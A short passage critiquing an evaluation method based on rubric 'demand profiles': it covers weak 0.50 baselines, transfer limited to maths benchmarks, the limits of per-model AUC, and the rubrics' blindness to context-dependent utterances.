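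The baselines were easy to beat because they scored 0.50, which is what any method scores if it makes the same prediction for every question. All the benchmarks are collections of maths questions, so the results show only that the method can carry information from one maths test to another, a much smaller change than from news to dialogue. An AUC calculated for each model measures how well the method orders questions by difficulty, and it can be high even when the method ranks two models in the wrong order.

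Demand profiles could in principle be used for genres, by rating a sample of phone calls or repair dialogues and comparing the ratings with each system's levels. But the rubrics rate the text of a question. "Stand it up" would probably rate low on nearly every scale, even when the system cannot see the pump. Zhou and colleagues designed the set of scales so that others can add to it, and a scale for how much an utterance depends on things outside the text would be a natural addition.
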